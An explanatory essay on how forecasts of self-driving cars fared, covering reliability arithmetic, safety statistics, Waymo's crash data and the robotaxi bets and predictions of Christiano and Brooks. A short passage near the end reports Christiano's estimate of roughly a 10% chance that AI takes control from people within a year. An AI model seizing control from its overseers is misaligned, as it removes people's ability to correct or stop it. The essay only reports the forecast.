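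Musk's incentives were the strongest. Since 2016, Tesla had sold customers a "Full Self-Driving" option for abilities the car did not yet have, and the option was worth more to anyone who thought those abilities were a year away. About ten days after Musk predicted a million robotaxis, Tesla sought to raise about $2 billion from investors. Kothari notes that the pay package shareholders approved for him in November 2025 depends partly on having one million robotaxis in operation. When investors sued over Tesla's statements about self-driving, a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the argument by Tesla's lawyers that Musk's remarks were "corporate puffery", the legal term for vague optimism that no sensible investor would rely on.

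Musk may have believed every date he announced. Because he had incentives to give optimistic dates, it is impossible to tell from his statements alone. People who repeat an optimistic date often enough may well come to believe it.

The record looks even more optimistic because companies and reporters choose which forecasts to publicize. Suppose twenty companies privately expect to launch their cars, one in each year from 2018 to 2037. The five with the earliest dates hold press events, and the other fifteen say nothing because a company gains little by announcing that it will be late. A reader of the news would find five forecasts between 2018 and 2022 and might reasonably take 2020 as the industry's view, although the midpoint of all twenty forecasts is between 2027 and 2028. Reporters then choose among the public statements, and a headline about robot cars filling the roads in five years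 attracts more readers than one about a decade of testing.

Levin wrote in October 2015 that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to be a decade or more away. The executives were too pessimistic about rides, since Waymo began selling them without a driver five years later, but they were about right about a car that people could buy. Few people remember their forecast, and Levin himself used it mainly as a contrast with Google's more exciting one. He also reported that Google's progress had spurred the world's carmakers to act. Ten months later, Ford announced 2021 as the launch date for its autonomous car.

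### The engineers Christiano asked

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the story of wild overoptimism about self-driving cars is largely wrong. In 2016 he offered people even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. In 2023 he recalled that almost everyone he had spoken to thought 50% was too high, including three people who worked on self-driving cars and said the figure seemed crazy. The only sources he could find for the supposed optimism were the prices investors paid for self-driving companies, vague headlines, and Musk.

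A company can make a large investment without much confidence that it will succeed. If a project costs $2 billion and would be worth $40 billion if it succeeded, it is worth funding at any probability above 5%. A board that privately gave it one chance in ten should go ahead. It would then set its engineers a target date, and might well announce it.

The engineers are weaker evidence. There were only three of them, and Christiano was describing their views seven years later. He was also looking for people to bet against him, which tends to turn up people who disagree. Ten cities by 2023 is a harder target than a first service by 2020, so an engineer could have dismissed his bet and still expected Google to launch on time. But that engineer could hardly have believed the boldest promises, since self-driving cars would almost certainly have had to work in far more than ten cities to provide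 most of Lyft's rides in 2021.

Some of the optimists were engineers, which is a harder problem for Christiano. Urmson had built robotic vehicles at Carnegie Mellon before he ran Google's project, and in 2015 few people could have known more about how often its cars needed help. Ford's chief technical officer, Raj Nair, joined its chief executive in announcing the 2021 car. These people can't be dismissed as salesmen who didn't understand the product. Christiano could also have found bold dates from companies other than Musk's, since Ford, GM and Lyft had all published theirs.

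But people who run engineering projects also have to set targets, hire staff and defend budgets, and a date that helps them do this is likely to be earlier than their honest median estimate. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes an interview in which Urmson, who had left Google to found another self-driving company, expected by 2019 that self-driving cars would take decades to spread everywhere. This is only a weak sign that his earlier date was a stretch target, because spreading everywhere is a later milestone than a first sale and he had four more years of evidence.

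Christiano is therefore probably right that the typical engineer in 2016 was more sceptical than the headlines suggested. Levin's remark about car executives, made at the time rather than recalled later, also supports this. Some well-informed people expected a launch within a few years, but nobody can say how many, or how confident they were, because hardly any of them gave a numerical forecast.

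## Why a successful demonstration was still years from a service

Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project arranged a ride around Palo Alto for Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the car had driven perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix six years after that ride. A service needs to fail less often than a good driver over millions of miles, and passengers can't judge that from one perfect trip.

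### What a perfect ride shows

Suppose that in every mile, a car has the same probability p of making a mistake that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without such a mistake is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one car fails once in 100 miles on average and another fails once in 1,000,000. The first has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of completing a ten-mile ride without a failure, and the second has a 99.999% chance. After one failure-free ride, a passenger who started with even odds on which car it was should be only about 53% confident that it was the better one.

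A service with 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would have 2,000 serious failures a day if the cars averaged one every 100 miles, and one every five days if they averaged one every million miles.

The same formula applies to the ten 100-mile routes that Google's team completed by 2010. A car that needs rescuing once in 100 miles on average has a 37% chance of finishing any one of them without a rescue. Since the team could retry a route after a failure, it would need about 27 attempts on average to complete all ten. A car thousands of times too unreliable to carry the public without a driver could therefore have completed the routes.

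Some miles are harder to drive than others, and the people giving a demonstration can choose the route, the hour and the weather. This usually makes demonstrations look even better. Karpathy said that he is "very unimpressed by demos", especially those that someone has prepared just to show him, and only a little more impressed by those he can interact with.

### The march of nines

Americans in 2013 had one reported crash for about every 530,000 miles of driving, one reported injury for every 1.3 million and one death for every 92 million, according to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. One serious failure per million miles is therefore a reasonable target for a first service, but a car that fails once every 100 miles would have to improve tenfold four times to reach it.

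| Miles per serious failure | Perfect ten-mile rides | Failures a day in a fleet driving 200,000 miles | Years needed at one year per step | Years needed at two and a half years per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 200 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 2 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |

Karpathy calls this the "march of nines", after the nines that accumulate in the second column. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he said that each further nine takes the same amount of work. A forecaster who knew exactly how reliable the car was and how reliable it had to be could still misjudge the launch date by six years, by expecting each nine to take one year when it took two and a half.

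He didn't say how long each nine takes, but he recalled that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. This is weak evidence, because he was unsure of the number and Tesla had no driverless service when he left. The ten years between Google's announcement in 2010 and Waymo's launch in 2020 would also fit four nines at 2.5 years each, but that may be a coincidence, since nobody published the rate of serious failures for either year.

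Progress is rapid even when each nine takes the same amount of work. At two and a half years per nine, the failure rate halves every nine months. This can still mislead the people doing the work, because the first of the four steps eliminates 90% of the failures. On a graph of failures per mile, the work would then look almost finished with three steps left. This may be part of why engineers as experienced as Chris Urmson hoped for a launch within about four years.

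When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy replied that it had already taken much longer and still wasn't finished. Carnegie Mellon had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Karpathy thinks the job won't be done until cars drive themselves on such a scale that people no longer need a licence.

### Why each solved problem reveals others

Most of the later nines come from situations that are individually very rare. An example with invented numbers shows why they take so long to deal with. Suppose a car can't handle three groups of situations:

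- 10 common kinds, each of which comes up once in 1,000 miles.
- 100 uncommon kinds, each of which comes up once in 100,000 miles.
- 1,000 rare kinds, each of which comes up once in 10 million miles.

The common kinds together cause a failure every 100 miles, the uncommon ones every 1,000 and the rare ones every 10,000. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month will meet each common kind about 100 times in the first month, so engineers can soon identify and fix all ten. The fleet then fails about a tenth as often, but engineers have 100 uncommon kinds left to fix and see each of them only about once a month. After they fix those, the fleet still fails ten times a month, and nearly every failure is of a kind nobody has seen before. Those problems were there from the beginning, but the more frequent failures made them hard to notice.

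In this example, each nine requires ten times as many fixes as the one before, and far more driving to find each problem. Karpathy's claim that every nine takes equal work is plausible only if engineers get better at finding and fixing problems about as fast as the work grows, for example through larger fleets, better simulators and software that learns general lessons. Patel gave the example of a person waving a car down the road. A system with some common sense can respond sensibly without special training for that scene, so one improvement may cover hundreds of rare kinds of situation at once. Karpathy, who described reality as full of "pockets of behavior that need patching", was less sure how much of this modern AI provides without extra work.

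Fixes can also expose a car to new problems. A car programmed to be cautious waits at a busy junction until the road is clear. Once engineers change it to edge forward, it has to interpret drivers who wave it through, change their minds or block its way.

Ordinary events can combine in ways that are even harder to foresee. In the 2023 crash that took GM's Cruise cars off the road, another vehicle first struck a pedestrian and threw them into the Cruise car's path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, as each enough to shut down a whole programme. A company with a good average failure rate can therefore still lose its service to one rare event.

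Large fleets meet rare situations much more often. A situation that arises once every million miles would come up about once a century for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, so they would have met it once or twice. In 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to meet it about four times a week. At this scale a company can't avoid rare situations, but it can collect enough examples to learn from them.

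### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a company believes it has built a car that is safe enough. Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive, without causing a death, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

They started from 32,719 deaths in 2013 over roughly 3 trillion miles, which gives a rate F of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the test cars were exactly as deadly as that, the chance of n miles with no deaths would be (1 − F)^n. When this chance falls to 5%, luck is no longer a good explanation for a clean record:

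(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The arithmetic is right and the inputs are reasonable. The calculation treats each death as a separate failure, but some crashes kill several people, so the true requirement is slightly higher. The rate also covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is a rough benchmark for a car that works only in certain cities.

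A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Google's 1.3 million miles were less than 0.5 per cent of that distance.

The test is also hard for a safe car to pass. It is designed so that a car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and a car with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. If there is one death, the car must drive about 435 million miles to pass. Kalra and Paddock therefore worked out more realistic tests that allow some deaths, injuries or crashes.

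| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than that of human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a car 20% better than human drivers is better (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

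Even these figures hold only if the car stays the same throughout. Engineers keep changing the software, and a strict tester would restart the count with each version.

When Ford and Lyft announced their dates in 2016, no company could have known from its own test drives whether its cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, staged scenarios and small pilot services. Waymo opened in Phoenix after driving far less than 275 million miles, so that threshold did not delay the first launch, but it did give companies a good reason to start in one place and expand slowly.

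### A measure that misled

For years the most popular public measure of progress was the disengagement rate. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time a driver switched off the automation because it had failed or safety required it. Dividing test miles by disengagements gives the miles per disengagement, which looks like the first column of the march of nines.

| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Other companies |
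|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | Delphi 18 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | |
| 2020 | 29,945 | Cruise 28,520 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Zoox 60,682, Nuro 646 |

The first row comes from Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*. The conclusion it drew from the figures was correct at the time, since a car that needs help every 18 miles is plainly not ready. Such figures were much less useful for comparing the leading companies. The 2020 figures, from The Robot Report, put Cruise almost level with Waymo. Three years later Cruise lost its permits, and by September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly.

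The trend in disengagements was just as misleading. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in 2018. A forecaster who assumed that it would keep halving every year would have expected about 1.4 million miles per disengagement by 2025. Consumer Watchdog calculated that the actual figure was about one-seventieth of that, which was lower than in 2020. Anyone relying on that figure might have concluded that Waymo had stopped improving.

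A disengagement is often not a serious failure, because a cautious test driver takes over early, sometimes when the car would have coped. The Robot Report notes that each company decides for itself what to count, which led Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) to call disengagements a "messy statistic". A company can improve its figure by testing on quiet streets, or worsen it by trying new software in difficult places. Because disengagement reports cover testing, they leave out the commercial trips on which a mature system does much of its driving.

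The companies themselves criticized disengagements as a measure, although Waymo had presented its figure as good news a year earlier. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Waymo saying that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its cars' abilities. Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Cruise had just improved by 134% on the measure, so Vogt had little to gain from attacking it.

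The California DMV announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had been overreporting routine events that had nothing to do with safety. Companies must now report a takeover when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.

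### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Crashes are a much better measure than disengagements, but they became useful only after Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo now regularly publishes a comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta.

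| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment matters, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

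The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. If Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

The comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that its cars do better than a careful, sober driver. The cars can also request advice from remote staff, so the figures describe the whole service. Waymo chose the methods, but it publishes the data so that others can check its analysis.

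Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tested the conclusion with a different method. They read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have told the police about. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars were much less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle in front.

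The human benchmark is the most debatable part of both studies. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's focuses on the busy streets where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes, while the other averages over the whole urban area and uses only police reports. The studies also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. They still find reductions of 90% and 76% in the city, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the advantage much more than whether there is one.

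Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which helps to explain why fewer people were hurt but not why there were fewer crashes. Neither study covers Tesla or Waymo's other competitors because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none over that distance, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Waymo has since passed Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles in total, but that threshold applies only to a record without any deaths, compared with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo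 says it hasn't yet driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

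## Paul Christiano's even-odds bets on robotaxis in ten cities

Paul Christiano bet at even odds that robotaxis would be operating in ten American cities by July 2023. This is one of the few self-driving forecasts with a probability attached. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) says he made about a dozen such bets and lost them all.

### A 60% forecast and its review

Christiano knew little about self-driving cars. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about them and an hour or two on the forecast. He mainly wanted to test the general principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident a technology's current limits will last.

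In April 2016 Christiano put the probability at 60%, so even odds gave him only a small advantage, an average gain of $20 on a $100 bet. He accepted this because he wanted to make his position clear and bet with as many people as possible. After making the bets, he lowered his estimate to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018.

At the deadline only Phoenix clearly qualified. One reader of Christiano's review listed eight cities where Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, was operating, had announced plans or seemed to be hiring. Another replied that even San Francisco was doubtful, because Waymo and Cruise both had waiting lists there and Cruise limited many users to half the city and to the hours between 10 pm and 5 am. The bets required ten cities, so these disputes didn't affect the outcome.

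Looking back, Christiano thought 30% to 40% would have been a better forecast on the evidence available in 2016, because ten cities is a lot, things usually take longer than people expect, and sceptical experts may know about obstacles they can't easily describe. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and the regulations were good enough for companies to open services, so when the tenth city got one depended on things that were hard to foresee, such as the pandemic, which set back ride-hailing. Still, his default guess was that events had gone about as well as he should have expected.

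### What one miss is worth

| Forecast | Brier score after the miss | Brier score if ten cities had opened | Expected Brier score if the true chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Given the actual result, 10% scores best and 60% scores worst, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. The last column shows what Christiano meant by calling 10% and 60% about equally unreasonable. If the true chance was 35%, the middle of his revised range, both forecasts were off by 25 percentage points and would score 0.29 on average. The 10% forecast scored much better because the event didn't happen, which was the more likely outcome.

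The miss is also weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. Someone who said 30% gave the miss a probability of 0.7, and someone who said 60% gave it 0.4, so the miss favours the 30% forecaster by 1.75 to 1. If you had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be the right one, you would now be about 64% confident in the lower one. Reaching 95% would take about six independent misses in a row. The miss is even weaker evidence that 10% was a better forecast than 30%, since it favours 10% by only 0.9 to 0.7.

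### A dozen bets on one event

Losing a dozen bets is much stronger evidence against a forecast than losing one if the bets are independent. If Christiano had bet on twelve independent events, each with a 60% chance of happening, he would have had about one chance in 60,000 of losing every bet. Losing them all would have been overwhelming evidence that his 60% estimate was wrong.

But the dozen bets count as roughly one observation for judging his calibration, because they all depended on the same event. If his 60% estimate was right, he had a 40% chance of losing them all. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, but these add little evidence, because he was bound to lose them too if fewer than ten cities had a service.

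The correlation also made the bets riskier. Suppose he staked $100 on each of twelve bets and his 60% estimate was right. His expected gain would be $240 whether or not the events were independent. If they were independent, he would have about a 16% chance of losing money overall. If all twelve bets depended on a single event, he would have a 40% chance of losing the full $1,200.

The bets provide some evidence about other people's views, since anyone who accepted even odds presumably thought the chance was below 50%. But someone at 45% and someone at 5% could have taken the same bet and won the same amount, so the bets can't show which of them had the better forecast.

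### When the tenth city opened

A reader commenting on his review asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet again with a deadline of July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was that it would take 2.5 years for ten of the 50 largest American cities to have a service in which "a member of the public can hail a self-driving car". He had first written 2 years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable his forecasts were. GreaterWrong's *Autonomous Vehicles* dates the review to 29 July 2023, so the 2.5 years ended in late January 2026.

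At that point Waymo had public riders in six cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and, most recently, Miami. On 24 February it opened in four more, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) gave the new total as ten metropolitan areas. On this count, Christiano's median was less than four weeks early.

Waymo usually opens a city in two stages. It first invites people who have signed up in its app, and weeks or months later it lets anyone hail a car.

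| City | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Before 2026 | Before 2026 |
| Miami | January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Orlando | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | By 21 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Nashville | 7 April 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
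| San Diego, Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | Not by mid-October 2026 |

Most of the 2026 dates come from Waymo's announcements, including *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) for Miami and Orlando and *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The Houston date is the date of a local news report, Taylor (2026), *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*.

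Whether an invited rider counts as "a member of the public" is debatable. On the first day of a launch, only a few selected people can get a car. But nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list had ridden in Dallas before the service opened to everyone there, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and it is hard to call a service with that many riders private.

The count also depends on how the 50 largest cities are defined. In 2026, when Waymo had reached 11 cities, Christiano wrote that all of them were among the 50 largest. That is true if cities are ranked by the population of their metropolitan areas, but Orlando ranks only about 60th by population within the city limits.

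| Who must be able to ride | How cities are ranked | Tenth city | Date | After the 2.5-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited riders | Metropolitan area | Four opened together | 24 February 2026 | Under 4 weeks |
| Invited riders | City limits | Nashville | 7 April 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Anyone | Metropolitan area | Houston | By 21 August 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Anyone | City limits | San Antonio or San Diego, on the same day | 14 October 2026 | About 8.5 months |

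These dates are based only on Waymo's service. Christiano's forecast allowed any company, so a competitor's service in another large city could only have made the date earlier.

The four answers are almost eight months apart, although everyone agrees on the facts. Christiano used a fairly strict reading. In his 2026 comment, he noted that a few of the 11 cities probably still had waiting lists, and he guessed that his forecast would come true in a little under three years. If Orlando counts, the forecast took three years and about three weeks to come true.

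Christiano's forecast was good even if we use the latest date. He expected a wait of 30 months, and the actual wait was between 31 and 39. He came this close even though Cruise, which accounted for much of the expansion people expected in July 2023, stopped carrying passengers three months later. He would also have won the new bet about two years early.

### Half of a city's commutes

Christiano gave a later median of 3.5 years, or the end of January 2027, for ten cities that also met the stricter condition on commutes. He proposed multiplying the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area.

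This is hard to work out because a commuter needs both home and workplace to be in the service area. Suppose the weather lets the cars run on 95% of days, and the service area includes 60% of homes and 60% of workplaces. If where people live is unrelated to where they work, only 36% of commutes qualify (0.6 × 0.6), and the weather reduces that to 34%, which fails. If everyone who lives in the area also works there, the figure is 57% (0.95 × 0.6), which passes. Real cities are somewhere in between, because many jobs are in the central districts that robotaxis cover first.

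How much of a city a service covers also depends on where the city's boundaries are. Waymo began with 60 square miles in both Miami and Nashville. The city of Miami has only about 36 square miles of land, so the service area could include most of it. Nashville's limits take in nearly 500 square miles, so 60 is about an eighth. In September, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) acknowledged a similar point made by Waymo's critics, that the service didn't cover whole cities, let alone their suburbs.

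The service areas are growing quickly. In October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area in about a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. But Waymo announces its coverage in square miles, and converting that into commutes requires data on where people live and work. Christiano guessed in 2026 that he would meet this target slightly early, but unless someone does the conversion, people may still be arguing about whether he met it after the date has passed.

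### Was 10% really too low?

The later openings also help in judging Christiano's claim that 10% would have been unreasonable in 2016. July 2023 was about 7.25 years after his April 2016 forecast. On the most generous count, robotaxis opened in a tenth city 9.9 years after the forecast, which is 1.36 times as long.

Suppose that in April 2016 a forecaster correctly picked February 2026 as the median but gave only a 10% chance of success by July 2023. If the forecaster considered taking 1.36 times as long as the median as likely as arriving 1.36 times as fast, they must also have given a 90% chance of success by about September 2029. That puts 80% of the probability in a window of just over six years, which is very confident for a technology that had no public service yet. A forecaster with the same median who gave a 35% chance of success by July 2023 would have needed an 80% window from about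 2019 to 2043, assuming a bell-shaped curve on the same proportional scale. That window is very wide, but it was easier to defend in 2016.

Christiano's judgement seems a little harsh, because someone with a later median could have said 10% without being so confident. With a median of 2035 and the same kind of curve, a 10% chance by July 2023 implies a very wide range of possible dates, and a chance of nearly one in five by February 2026. A 10% forecast was unreasonable for someone who expected robotaxis in the mid-2020s but defensible for someone who expected them in the 2030s. Many of those who bet against Christiano may have been in the second group, since self-driving services have, according to his 2026 comment, spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

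Christiano put the actual speed at about the 20th percentile of his expectations. This presumably means he had thought a faster outcome about 80% likely, which fits a forecast of 60% by July 2023 and about 80% by 2026.

### Christiano's forecasts for AI

In July 2023 Christiano also gave roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as "low-cost simulations of arbitrary human experts". He thought these would "end life as we know it", for better or worse. He explained in the comments that they might be weaker than human experts in some respects but make up for it by being stronger, faster or cheaper in others.

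The 30% figure matched his revised estimate for robotaxis, but he based it on thousands of hours of thinking about AI and hundreds spent forecasting it. One reader fairly objected that extra hours don't help someone whose model is flawed. People working on self-driving cars had tended to think 30% was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected tended to think it was too low. He wrote that his AI predictions had missed about equally often in both directions. He also thought his overall record was quite good, but told readers not to believe him about that.

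By November 2026 his timeline was much shorter. He was the head of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he said that "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow", there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year". Earlier in the interview he had described such systems as "much better than humans at almost everything", and said that people would have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them".

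A 30% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 3.5% a year (1 − 0.7^(1/10)). One third in a single year is more than nine times as high, and the event is more demanding than the one he defined in 2023. But the one-third estimate assumes that developers don't slow down, and he thought it "pretty likely" that they would need to in some way. If he gives slowing down much chance of happening, his unconditional probability must be lower than one third.

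His main reason was that AI companies are automating their own research. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying he expected this to rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into AI research.

News coverage focused on a different number, Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI takes control from people within a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview he called this "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. This is an estimate of harm, so it does not show a fall from the 30% he gave in 2023.

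Several other forecasters shortened their timelines that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) links many of the changes to a single report from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The problem with the dozen bets applies here too. If forecasters change their minds because of the same report and it is misleading, they will probably all be wrong.

The 2033 forecast has more than six years to run, but Christiano's new one comes due in mid-November 2027. If developers haven't slowed down by then, his Brier score will be about 0.11 if no such system exists and about 0.44 if one does. He thought the first outcome was twice as likely as the second. If developers do slow down, his condition will have failed and the forecast can't be scored. As with the waiting lists, people may disagree about whether they have slowed down, because he didn't say how much slowing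 would count.

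## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and the pessimism of 2018 to 2022

Christiano was too hopeful about robotaxis in 2016. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought nearly everyone was, and he has left the best-documented record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He promised to grade them every January until then, and so far he has. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". For driving, that verdict depends heavily on the kind of date he chose and on what he counts as driverless.

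### What the dates mean

Brooks used three kinds of date:

- "No earlier than" (NET) 2028 means that the event won't happen before 2028.
- "By" (BY) 2031 means that it will have happened by 2031.
- "Not in my lifetime" (NIML) means that it won't happen before 2050.

A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window.

Brooks chose his dates by looking at how far a technology had already come. If nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, he thought it was a very long way off. A prototype was still a long way off, while something already in wide use that needed only gradual improvement might come fairly soon. Driverless cars had been at the prototype stage since at least 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks wrote that researchers spent the next thirty years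 mostly on the driving and did very little about how the cars would pick people up, drop them off or deal with the police.

Brooks also expected people to adopt working technology slowly. His example was IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996 because the old system was running out of them. By the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admitted that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

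Brooks's driving milestones were therefore about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations. He thought cities would have to change first, with special lanes for driverless cars, marked stops like bus stops, and districts closed to human drivers.

### The driving predictions so far

The grades below come from the January 2026 scorecard, except those marked July in the table. Those come from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), in which Brooks graded several predictions early.

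| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade | Late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motorway lane for driverless cars only | NET 2021 | Correct | No such lane | Borne out |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | NET 2022 | Hasn't happened, because people help the cars remotely | Cruise opened a service in San Francisco in February 2022 | Borne out |
| The same in ten major cities, with cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Correct, and unlikely before 2050 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026, with cars that are only taxis | Borne out |
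| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Correct (July) | Waymo is in 15 | Almost certainly borne out |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Correct (July) | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Borne out |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that stop anywhere, even if only in part of it | NET 2032 | Seems to have come eight years early, but people help the cars | Waymo has run such a service in San Francisco since 2024 | Overtaken, though Brooks disagrees |
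| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | NET correct, BY in "grave danger" (July) | No city has done it | NET borne out, BY open |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | None yet | Not yet | Open |
| Most US cities ban human drivers from most of their downtown | NET 2045 | None yet | Not yet | Open |

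The 2018 post gives 2022 for the first taxi service, but both of the 2026 posts give 2021. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the result, because the service that could prove the prediction wrong, Waymo's in the suburbs of Phoenix, opened to the public in October 2020, before either date. Brooks (2020) had already argued, reasonably, that this service wouldn't count, partly because few Americans would think of Chandler, the suburb where it ran, as a major city.

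The 50-city prediction is safe for a slightly different reason from the one Brooks gave. In July he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and couldn't see how it would then reach 50 in 2027. His count was out of date, since Waymo had opened in its eleventh city in April. But going from 15 to 50 would still mean opening in 35 cities in one year, compared with ten in 2026. The prediction would be less safe if "city" meant only the area inside the city limits. Brooks noted that Chandler was the 84th largest city in the country, so Waymo's Phoenix service alone would cover at least two of the top hundred.

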